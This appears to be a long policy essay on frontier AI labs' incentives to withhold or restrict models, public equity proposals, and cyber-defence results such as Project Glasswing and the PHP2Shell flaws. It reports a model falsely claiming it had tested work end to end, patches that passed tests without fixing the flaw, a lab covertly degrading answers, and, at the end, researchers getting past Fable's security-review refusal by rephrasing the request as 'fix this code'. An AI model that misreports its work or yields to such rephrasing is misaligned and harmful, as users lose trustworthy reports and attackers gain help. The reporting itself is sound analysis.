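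One participant guessed that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries. The same computing power would bring in only about $180,000 from customers, based on PitchBook's estimate of Anthropic's gross margin. The first few chips are probably worth the higher amount to researchers and later ones much less, because staff run out of time to direct and check the work. If both numbers were right for every chip, Anthropic would have stopped selling to customers long ago.

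A lab's need for finance also depends on who owns it. In June, Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* reported that Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff that going public later could be an advantage if AI looked likely to start improving itself quickly. A private company can more easily give up a year of sales growth to build a lead, though Altman may have had other reasons.

### Withholding with a narrow lead

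Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, from July 2026, argues that the best strategy depends on the size of a lab's lead. A lab far ahead of its competitors should sell its model at a high markup. Labs that are tied should sell products built on their models, because selling access alone won't earn much. A lab with a narrow lead, as OpenAI and Anthropic then had, might do best to keep its strongest model to itself and use it to build products that competitors can't build with older models.

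A narrow lead reduces what a lab can earn by selling access, but it also reduces the value of exclusive use, since competitors will soon have a similar model. If a lab is five months ahead and needs three months to build a product, it has the market to itself for two months. Withholding the model is then profitable only if customers find the product hard to switch away from. The lab would also be competing in industries it knows little about. One interviewed researcher, who worked at a frontier lab, expected labs to trade with other companies for this reason.

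Big Technology considers the scenario unlikely. It would probably destroy the labs' revenue from selling access just as they prepared to go public. In an interview that week, Altman rejected the idea and said of OpenAI's technology, "I want to put that in everyone's hands." He also called the concentration of power with AI "terrifying". The statement is some evidence of OpenAI's intentions, because customers would remember it if OpenAI broke its word. But OpenAI had good reason to reassure them whatever its plans were, since few companies would build on a model they expected to lose access to.

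The scenario hasn't fully happened, since both companies were still selling frontier models in December. Anthropic's Model 2 comes closest, but the company used it for its own work and didn't build a range of exclusive products on it.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), from Apollo Research, suggests that labs might keep their models internal for longer if they expect one company to take the whole market, since they would have little reason to release anything until they had a model strong enough to win. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that a company can give an internal model access to data and systems that it would never open to a model its customers use. Both arguments concern incentives, and neither shows that any lab already gains more by keeping its best model than by releasing it.

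### Selling to everyone except competitors

A lab can also sell its model but give competitors a worse version. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models a lab that sells access to other software companies while competing with them for customers. The lab can slow down their requests, limit the features they get, or keep the strongest model for itself and a few partners.

Suppose a lab earns $50 from each customer of its own coding agent and $10 from each customer of a competing agent that runs on its model. If the lab worsens the competitor's access to the model, it gains $40 for each customer who switches to its own agent and loses $10 for each who switches to an agent that runs on another lab's model. The lab therefore profits from worsening access if it loses fewer than four customers to agents on other labs' models for each one its own agent gains.

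In Besanson's model, the lab discriminates more when its own products have high margins, and less when it charges more for access or when competitors can easily leave. Besanson judged that Anthropic had little reason to discriminate in consumer products but more in coding, where Claude Code competes with agents built on Claude. The parameters for individual companies rest partly on judgement. The model also has only one supplier, while real coding companies can switch to OpenAI or Google, so it probably overstates the danger.

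#### Fable's limits on AI development

Anthropic restricted a different group of competitors when it launched Fable 5 on 9 June. It limited the model's help with developing frontier language models, including work on training data pipelines, systems that spread training over many chips, and AI chip design. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says most AI research should be unaffected.

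Anthropic at first hid these limits from users. Fable still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made the answer less useful. Anthropic did tell users when its biology and cybersecurity safeguards switched them to another model. Within hours of the launch, researchers found the policy in the 319-page system card and objected. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic responded to the objections the next day by making the limits visible. It then openly sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8 or, for developers using the API, refused them and gave a reason. Anthropic kept the limits themselves, though Willison thought it should have dropped them too.

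Anthropic said it feared "accelerating other AI developers" whose models might pose similar risks without equally good safeguards. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, and it argued that filters would stop the developers most willing to break that rule. In the original wording, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic also cited the ability of recent models to speed up their own development.

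Outsiders can't tell from the limits whether this was the real motive, because four possible motives would all lead to the same filter. A lab might block rivals' research to slow down reckless competitors or to protect its profits. Transformer adds that Anthropic may have wanted to keep the technology from foreign adversaries, or to build a lead large enough that it could later pause.

Some evidence could help distinguish the safety explanation from the commercial one. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, proposed in Fortune (2026) that the leading lab should agree not to use its own best model for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. A lab that cared only about slowing AI down might accept this. Anthropic didn't, but a lab that thinks its safeguards are better than everyone else's has a sincere reason to stay ahead. A fairer test is whether a competitor with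 equally good safeguards could get an exemption. Anthropic's description of the limits doesn't mention one, which slightly favours the commercial explanation.

The limits probably didn't hold competitors back much in June. Anthropic found in tests that the underlying model was not close to replacing its senior researchers, and the company saw no sustained doubling in its pace of AI progress that it could attribute to AI. But the limits did a lot of political damage, even though they affected very little of Fable's traffic. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, called them "secret sabotage" and said they greatly strengthened the argument that labs use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

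Andy Konwinski objects to Anthropic's limits in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, arguing that even if the company meant well, it was wrong to assume the decision was its to make. Konwinski wants a well-funded research commons where scientists could work at the frontier without joining a lab, but concedes that it could not match the largest labs' budgets. Without access to the labs' best models, researchers there would have to work with weaker ones.

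### What formal models of openness add

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) analyses how open a developer chooses to make its model, on a scale from 0 (no release) to 1 (fully open). A specialist firm then adapts the model. The developer earns a share of the resulting revenue if the model is closed, but only an improved reputation if it is fully open.

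Suppose the developer gets half the revenue from a closed model, the reputation from an open one is worth half of what the adapted model would earn, and running costs are 10% of revenue. The formulas then give these payoffs, in arbitrary units:

| The model's initial performance | Fully open | Almost fully closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.175 | 0.04 |
| 1.0 | −0.275 | 0.40 |

The developer releases the weak model openly because it needs the specialist's improvements, and keeps the strong one closed because it sells well without them. This fits companies such as Google, which publishes the weights of its smaller models and keeps its best ones closed. But Qiu and colleagues assume that releasing a stronger model openly costs more, which partly explains the result.

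Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, add competition over time. Their developer sets a fee and decides how much information and help to publish, knowing that a competitor will arrive later. Its customer meanwhile learns how to use the model, and that experience makes switching less attractive. Xu and colleagues find three strategies:

- **Harvest:** If the customer learns little, the developer publishes everything, charges a high fee and accepts that the customer will leave.
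- **Defend:** If the customer learns more, the developer still charges a high fee but publishes less, so that switching is harder.
- **Dominate:** If the customer learns a lot, the developer charges a low fee and publishes more than under Defend, though not everything. It relies on the customer's experience to prevent a switch.

A law that requires full openness can backfire. A developer that was charging a low fee to keep its customer may conclude that the customer will now leave anyway, and raise the fee, so the customer invests less in using the model. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap", and it can disappear if customers can take their experience to another supplier.

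*Beyond Private or Public* (2025) gives a more general rule, in which a developer excludes users until the extra profit today equals the value of the future users, technology and reputation it loses. This is similar to the sell-or-keep comparison, except that the developer can also choose an option between selling and keeping.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models labs that race for a prize while their research adds to a danger they all share. If every lab publishes its findings immediately, none can get ahead, so each of N labs wins with probability 1/N and has less reason to race. A delay before publication restores part of a lab's head start. The result depends on every lab publishing all its findings immediately. Open weights alone don't meet that condition, because a developer can release them while keeping its training methods secret.

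These economic models help explain why a profit-seeking lab might open one AI model and close another. They can't predict when a lab will stop selling altogether, because nobody has measured the profits from exclusive use.

### Four conditions for labs to take most of the gains

Withholding can pay without giving the labs a large share of the economy. A profit of $45 billion would be less than 0.04% of world output. For lab capital to take most of the gains from AI, four things would have to be true:

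1. The labs have a lasting lead.
2. Their AI can replace other firms' workers and expertise.
3. They control enough computing power and physical assets to use it.
4. Governments don't redistribute much of the income.

Of these, the lead has the weakest evidence so far. Most estimates put open-weight models four to eight months behind closed ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an older estimate of six months to a year. Even a year would be short compared with the time it takes to replace most firms in an industry.

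Competition also makes the labs' models lose value faster. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found that the capability gap between the frontier and the best open model roughly halved over its sample, from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations. In the paper's economic model, this roughly doubles the pressure that reduces the value of closed models.

A lab can keep customers after it loses its technical lead, though. Taboga points out that some buyers want a supplier they can hold responsible, which they don't get by downloading a model. A lead could also last much longer than it did in 2026 if the labs' unreleased models greatly speed up research.

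There is better evidence that AI can replace expertise. In one of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5, six biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using AI, and each pair planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant-disease specialist did better than all three pairs with one. The exercise took 16 hours, and expert graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

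A lab with such a model might be able to enter crop science without hiring many crop scientists. But six pairs are a very small sample, the generalists still had PhDs, and they wrote plans without testing anything in a field. Anthropic's engineers also caught the model making mistakes that a competent colleague wouldn't, such as reporting that it had tested work end to end when it had not.

The labs have the least control over the physical assets, since they depend on outside suppliers even for chips. A lab that invents a better seed also needs land, field trials, regulatory approval and farmers willing to buy the seed. It could work with a seed company, but that company would want a share of the profit. As AI does more of the thinking, inputs that remain scarce, such as factories and approvals, may become more expensive.

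A sufficiently capable AI might lengthen its owner's lead, replace more experts, and design better chips and robots all at once. The conditions are therefore more likely to all hold than if they were independent. That still looks unlikely for the next few years, and much harder to judge after that.

### If AI replaces most labour

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel examine an economy where machines can do all the work. They start from Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth naturally becomes more concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. When owners bought more hammers, each extra hammer was worth less without another worker to hold it, so returns fell and wages rose. Robots that need no workers would remove this limit on returns.

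The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines how far the limit disappears. It measures how easily firms can replace workers with capital. In a standard model, the ratio of capital income to labour income is proportional to (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ), where K/L is capital per worker. Suppose capital earns a third of all income and capital per worker rises tenfold. Capital's share then falls to about 5% if σ is 0.5 and rises to about 61% if σ is 2. Most studies find that σ has been below 1, but Trammell and Patel expect AI to push it above 1.

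Capital income would then matter much more, and few people own much capital. Trammell and Patel put the American Gini coefficient (0 is perfect equality, 1 is one person having everything) at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for ownership of public shares. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares at all. Private companies, which most people can't invest in, grew from 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 to 19%.

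Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share could rise to 60% or 70% but doubts that it would approach 100%. For that to happen, machines would have to be perfect substitutes for people, or capital would have to keep growing faster than labour forever. Fast progress makes it harder for capital to keep growing because it makes existing machines obsolete. An investor who wants 4% a year from a machine that loses 10% of its value annually needs it to earn 14%. If better AI makes the machine lose half its value each year, the machine needs to earn 54%.

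According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, finds it contradictory to assume both that AI dominates everything and that today's property laws survive. He also expects people to find new kinds of valuable work, as they did when farming stopped employing most of them. That precedent is weaker if AI can learn the new work as soon as people invent it.

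If AI replaced most workers, the owners of chips, robots, factories and power stations would collect most of the income even if every lab had published its weights. Restriction mainly affects how much of capital's share goes to the labs' owners. Wide release could therefore stop labs from taking most of the gains and still leave most people with very little.

### The company, its founders and the public

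A lab could keep most of the value from its model while its founders receive only a small share. Any profit left after costs belongs to the shareholders, who may include employees, other technology companies and pension funds, and the government taxes part of it.

Wider share ownership spreads the profit only among people who can afford shares, and only once the company lets them invest. With taxation, the government can use part of the profit to help anyone it chooses. A windfall commitment is a company's advance promise to give away part of any profit above a very high threshold. A company gives up little by making this promise while such profits seem unlikely, but outsiders may find it hard to enforce later. With a public stake, the government owns part of the company and gets a share of its payments to shareholders.

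These invented examples show how much would go to the public or, in the first row, to pension savers if the lab paid out all its profit. They leave out existing taxes.

| Arrangement | If profit is $45 billion | If profit is $300 billion | Control over the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pension funds own 10% | $4.5 billion | $30 billion | Some votes |
| An extra 20% tax on profits | $9 billion | $60 billion | None |
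| A promise to give away half of profits above $100 billion | $0 | $100 billion | None |
| A 5% public stake | $2.25 billion | $15 billion | Depends on the terms |
| A 50% public stake with votes | $22.5 billion | $150 billion | Very large |

Trammell and Patel favour a progressive tax on capital, ideally one that many countries adopt together, because otherwise owners will invest wherever taxes are lower. An investor who sends all new money abroad would have twice as much capital there as at home after around a decade at a 5% return, but after only a year at a 100% return. Albrecht objects that capital taxes would hurt workers during the transition, since less investment means lower wages as long as firms still need people. Both could be right, because Albrecht is mostly discussing the path to full automation, and Trammell and Patel the economy that results.

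#### The 2026 proposals for public stakes

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every American a stake in AI's growth. The American Action Forum, a think tank, says OpenAI could donate shares to start it. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, reports a more specific version from July, in which each leading AI company would give up 5% of its equity. Tom's Hardware notes that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign of taking part.

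Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a compulsory and much larger transfer. The largest AI companies would pay a one-time 50% tax on their stock, in shares (Fortune, 2026). The public fund holding those shares would have voting rights and board seats, and would eventually send money to citizens. Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion and expected it to pay every American $1,000 a year. That would cost about $340 billion a year, or nearly 5% of the fund's value. At the same valuation and payout rate, Altman's 5% stake would pay each American about $100 a year.

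President Trump also said in June that the public could become a partner in AI companies, and The Next Web reports that this might include sending dividends to Americans. At least a dozen Republican offices in Congress opposed the idea, according to Transformer. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation.

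The labs might gain from a small government stake. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. A government that owned 5% of a lab would lose money if the lab failed, and it might hesitate to pass rules that lowered the share price.

A larger stake could even give the government a reason to support withholding. In the sell-or-keep example, a lab earns $32 billion if it sells its model and $45 billion if it doesn't. A government that owned half the lab would get $16 billion if the lab sold the model and $22.5 billion if it didn't. Withholding would give citizens a larger dividend but no access to the model, which could leave them worse off overall. Voting rights would help only if the fund's managers cared about customers as well as dividends.

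The American plans would also leave out people in other countries, even though the labs sell to them and could replace their work. Trammell and Patel expect that under full automation, poor countries would catch up with rich ones more slowly or not at all, because cheap labour would no longer attract investment. They think this makes redistribution between countries more valuable, but that such redistribution is even less likely than a global tax on capital.

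## What defenders do with the time a restriction buys

Restricting a model leaves customers worse off and can make a lab's owners richer, so supporters of a restriction need a public benefit to justify it. They mainly claim that it gives defenders a dangerous capability before attackers get it. Anthropic gave this reason for limiting Mythos Preview in April. Whether the public benefits depends on what defenders do with the extra time.

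### Toner's adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, calls this time an adaptation buffer, which The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* describes as the window between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* starts from the falling cost of reproducing a capability, as Sytsma's RAND study does. As that cost falls, a government has more and more people to watch. Toner imagines a world where a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, the authorities eventually have to watch anyone with enough land.

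Toner concludes that trying to control a capability forever would fail and would damage freedom. A limited delay is still useful if society uses it for defence, for example by helping power and water companies rework their security or by planning how the economy would recover from a large attack. Defenders get more time if developers put off the wide release of a capability, or if researchers forecast it sooner so that defenders can start work before it exists.

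For Mythos Preview, the buffer began no later than 24 February, when Anthropic's staff first used the model. If open models match it in May or June 2027, as Epoch's trend suggests, the buffer will have lasted about 15 months. If Anthropic had sold the model to everyone without safeguards on 7 April, the buffer would have lasted about six weeks. So the restriction probably accounts for most of the buffer, although attackers can do damage with weaker models.

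A long buffer helps only if the people who repair vulnerable systems get access to the capability or its results, if they finish the work in time, and if their fixes reach users before others catch up. The slowest step limits how many fixes users get. Suppose a model finds 1,000 flaws a month, reviewers can check 200, and maintainers (the people who look after a piece of software, often as volunteers) can fix 50. After 12 months, users have at most 600 fixes. Doubling the number of maintainers would raise that limit to 1,200, but a model that found flaws twice as fast wouldn't change it.

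### Project Glasswing's results

Alongside its partners' work in Project Glasswing, Anthropic scans open-source software itself and publishes the results. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November, almost seven months after the project began:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
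| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Not every row is a subset of the row above it, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without an outside review. Some of those 3,225 may be false alarms.

The security firm VulnCheck judges the record much more harshly in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It uses Anthropic's ledger, a public list with one entry for each finding that the company has reported or plans to report. Only 217 entries were marked as fixed, 15 more than in September. Poireault (2026) adds in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Anthropic had reported another 4,866 findings to maintainers. The rest of the 7,349 entries were mostly duplicates or findings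 that Anthropic had withdrawn.

Both counts include the same number of flaws reported to maintainers, since 217 and 4,866 add up to 5,083, but they differ on how many of those flaws maintainers had fixed. The ledger withholds a finding's details until its disclosure window closes, so maintainers had most likely already patched about 400 flaws that the ledger still listed as only reported.

VulnCheck's figure of 15 new fixes in two months also looks too low. An earlier review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), reported that the dashboard showed 421 patches in September. By November it showed 208 more.

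Even so, the 629 patches fix only 12% of the reported flaws. At about 100 patches a month, maintainers would need roughly three and a half years to deal with the rest, and open models could match Mythos Preview long before then. This projection is rough because Anthropic sent more than half of the reports after early September, and some reports will turn out to be wrong.

The public ledger also leaves out much of Glasswing. It doesn't record the flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco fix in their own products (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). Davison (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June. Anthropic reported that one Palo Alto Networks release had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. Oracle also moved from quarterly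 to monthly updates, according to The Next Web.

These are good signs, but they come from companies that want the project to look successful. The best evidence would be fewer break-ins at Glasswing's partners than at similar companies outside the project, and nobody has published that comparison.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it credits to Anthropic. It takes this as a reason to doubt that the flaws were very dangerous, but the number would also be low if the buffer had worked and defenders had fixed the flaws before attackers could use them.

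### Why fixing takes longer than finding

Finding flaws has become much easier. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that language models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Human review hasn't sped up in the same way. By early October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 possible flaws and had manually reviewed about 6,000.

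Anthropic responded by offering maintainers free scans. This gets reports out faster but leaves the volunteers to check the results themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 in VulnCheck's breakdown, the curl project had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and not yet assessed nine.

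That result is poor compared with the 94% accuracy on Anthropic's dashboard, but the two figures measure different things. The 94% covers only findings that outside firms reviewed, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the figure also counts duplicates and real bugs that maintainers decline to fix. Repeated reports of a known bug still take up maintainers' time, even when the bug is real.

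Maintainers can't easily tell which reports to read first, either. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way, according to Garrity. Delay also wastes work, since Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched when Anthropic reported them.

AI could take over more of the fixing, but so far it makes many mistakes. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on patching six serious and complicated flaws. The models rarely closed every known way to exploit a flaw without breaking something else. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying problem in place. Six difficult cases are weak evidence of how well models fix routine bugs, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released better models.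 But a maintainer who can't trust a patch still has to check it, which may take almost as long as writing one.

Somebody still has to install each fix. Anthropic warns that its count of patched flaws doesn't measure how many users have installed the patches. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tells organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. A small company with one part-time IT worker may struggle to keep up if updates arrive several times as often.

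### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, shows how defenders can waste a head start. On 21 October its developers released fixes for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider take control of a web server. According to the PHP Foundation's account, relayed in *Check Your PHP Version* (David, 2026), a developer had noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024, but the fix stalled for months. In August 2026, AI-assisted research showed how serious that flaw was.

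The maintainers therefore had about two months between learning how serious the problem was and releasing the fix. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first attempts to use the flaws came on 17 October, four days before the fix, and that mass activity began shortly after it. A patch protects the people who install it, but it also helps attackers find the flaws it fixes.

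Many website operators weren't ready. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes them spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had worked. Many servers also ran outdated versions of PHP. In December, Irei was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the flaws had been a real emergency or the security industry had overreacted.

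The PHP case shows that defenders can have two years' warning and still end up in a race of a few days. More time would have helped only if somebody had used it to finish the fix and list the servers that needed it. The case didn't involve a model restriction, so it can't show whether restricting models works.

### Withholding the method and changing the standard

Defenders have a much easier job when the fix already exists. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, working separately at each company and testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government first, restricted access to the findings and didn't publish their methods.

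The remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. These standards rely on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses of the older ones. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to finish their own switch several years from now, but they brought it forward to the first half of 2027. According to Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies had backed the US government's call for a faster switch three days before it was issued.

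Secrecy hinders defenders much less here than it does with a software bug, which a maintainer can't fix without knowing where it is. A bank can adopt the new standards without knowing how anyone would attack the old ones. The bank would still benefit from knowing which of its systems to change first, but the companies haven't named the affected algorithms.

Outsiders can't fully judge how urgent the switch to post-quantum encryption is, but they have sources other than the companies. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) quotes the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat. He didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it. Post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and many people will get it through automatic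 updates.

The NCSC kept its end-of-2030 deadline for moving the highest-priority systems, which is four years away. Other developers usually match a frontier model much sooner than that. If another lab's model finds the same weaknesses in 2027, organisations that work to the official deadline could be exposed for years. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to worry about this, since they point out that American labs aren't the only ones doing such research.

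### AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

Attackers increased their use of AI without waiting for Mythos. On 3 November, NCSC head Richard Horne warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. Experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws discovered (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

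*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) covers that second warning. The attackers combined freely available hacking software with cheap open models, or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers. They worked faster and more cheaply than people without such tools, but the NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses they exploited. It judged that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, though later tools may be stealthier.

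Japan has the clearest numbers. Reports of data leaks caused by unauthorised access rose from 166 in April to 303 in September, then reached 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to the Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026). That is 52 a day, up from about 10 a day in September. The total for the whole previous fiscal year was 1,256, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

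AI's share of this rise is uncertain. *Double Trouble* (2026), from the Japanese news site Nippon.com, attributes many of the attacks to AI tools, but the commission's table doesn't list causes. The table counts reports, so the same leak may be counted twice if a company and its contractor both report it. But the rise is too large for double counting to explain, unless companies suddenly changed how they report.

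These attacks count against a simple version of the argument for restriction, because criminals don't need the strongest model to break into a company that left an old password in place. An open model is good enough for that. The restriction may still have prevented worse attacks, but nobody can count attacks that didn't happen. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December the NCSC warned of "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. The NCSC advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours.

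### Who gets the help

Critics object that a narrow restriction helps the defenders who need help least. SecurityPal (2026), which sells security services, says that large companies make repairs quickly, while few are made in open-source software, which depends on volunteers for fixes. Small firms and most foreign ones were also outside Glasswing at first. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) object more broadly in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that limiting the spread of AI blocks good uses along with bad ones and gets harder as more developers appear.

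Some organisations outside the programme still benefit from it. A hotel in Portugal that uses Microsoft's software benefits from Microsoft's fixes if it installs the updates. But Microsoft won't fix the booking system that a local contractor wrote for the hotel, and neither the hotel nor the contractor could use Mythos Preview to check it.

The reply is that wider access also arms attackers. Before releasing Fable, Anthropic wrote, in a passage that Security Affairs quotes, that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of models like Mythos Preview. In this invented example, software has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders find them independently:

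| Access | Flaws that defenders fix | Share that attackers find | Unfixed flaws that attackers know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 20 | 5% | 4 |
| Wide, with weak safeguards | 60 | 50% | 20 |
| Wide, with strong safeguards | 60 | 8% | About 3 |

Wider access triples the number of fixes in each of the last two rows, but it makes users safer only if attackers gain very little from it. The NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough. That supports caution about releasing the strongest tools, at least until open models can do the same things.

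Developers can also share results without sharing the model. Anthropic does this with free scans for open-source projects, and the company could offer the same to small firms that write their own software. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts still saw repair as the main bottleneck when Anthropic reorganised its access programmes in October. If they're right, a developer that wants to make the most of the time a restriction buys should shift spending from finding more flaws to paying people to fix the ones it has already reported.

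### Biological risks and job losses

The cyber results don't carry over very well to other dangers. A software company can send one patch to millions of computers overnight, while a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. If defenders struggle to use several extra months even for software, they will probably struggle more with medicines.

Some biological defences could be quicker. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring for outbreaks, none of which requires a new drug. Governments could start all of these before anyone knows which pathogen an attacker might use, much as a bank can change its cryptography without knowing the attack. The cyber record can't show how long such measures would take, how well they would work, or how much a model like Mythos would help someone build a biological weapon.

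Job losses are a different kind of problem, with no attacker to beat or flaw to fix. Delaying a model's release might give workers time to retrain and governments time to improve unemployment insurance, but it would postpone the model's benefits for everyone else. The number of patches that volunteers wrote in seven months doesn't show whether a government would use that time well. Toner's argument is about misuse by people, and Toner is less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

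## Whether fast diffusion provokes overreaction

Some people who favour restriction argue that if a powerful capability spreads before anyone is ready for it, a disaster could frighten politicians into banning far more than they need to. By this argument, a slower release would protect AI's economic benefits as well as the people the capability might harm.

A response is an overreaction if its expected cost exceeds the expected harm it prevents, given what people knew when they chose it. Suppose officials see a 5% chance that criminals will use a flaw in a model to do $100 billion of damage, and suspending the model would halve that chance. The suspension prevents $2.5 billion of expected harm. If it costs the economy $1 billion, it is strong but proportionate, even if officials later learn that no criminal knew about the flaw. If officials instead see a 1% chance of an attack, the suspension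 prevents $500 million of expected harm and is an overreaction, even if an attack then happens.

A response can pass this test and still be a poor choice. If a new filter would avert $2 billion of harm for $100 million, officials who see the 5% risk should choose it.

Critics often use the word "overreaction" more loosely. A lab that loses a month of sales to a compulsory safety test has good reason to dislike the test, but the rule is still proportionate if it saves the public more than it costs everyone, including the lab.

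### The argument in four premises

The argument that fast diffusion provokes overreaction needs four things to happen:

1. A capability spreads faster than institutions can adapt to it.
2. Visible harm or job loss follows.
3. The public demands action.
4. The government acts in a hurry, with blunt rules that are hard to reverse.

The adoption surveys count against the claim about speed. Access to a model can spread in a day, but most firms still use AI lightly, so a tax authority probably has years to adapt. Criminals can adopt AI faster because they don't need approval from a legal department, so the claim is stronger for misuse than for jobs.

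Harm also has to be visible to provoke a reaction, and much of it may not be. If an insurer automates its claims work and stops hiring, the people it would have hired never find out. A hospital that is hacked may not learn whether the attacker used an AI model, let alone which one.

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explain how alarm can turn into public demand for action. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can think of an example. Each person who sounds worried makes the next more worried, and politicians who doubt the danger learn to keep quiet. But widespread worry often produces no law, because voters may care more about other things and the affected companies lobby hard against regulation.

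Hurried rules aren't always hard to reverse. A legislature can put an end date on an emergency law, and a minister can withdraw an order by letter.

If each of the four steps has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole sequence has a 41% chance. At 60% each, the chance is 13%. A restriction also has to reduce that chance by enough to outweigh its drawbacks.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

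The US government's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the clearest case from 2026 of a government rushing to restrict a model already in public use. The episode began with a test by Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power.

Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read Amazon's findings at Anthropic's request and described them in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable some code with known flaws and some with flaws they had planted. Fable refused to review the code for security problems, but it wrote patches when they asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the patches.

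A model has to find a flaw before fixing it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses. In one case, according to Anthropic, Fable also produced code that showed how to exploit a flaw.

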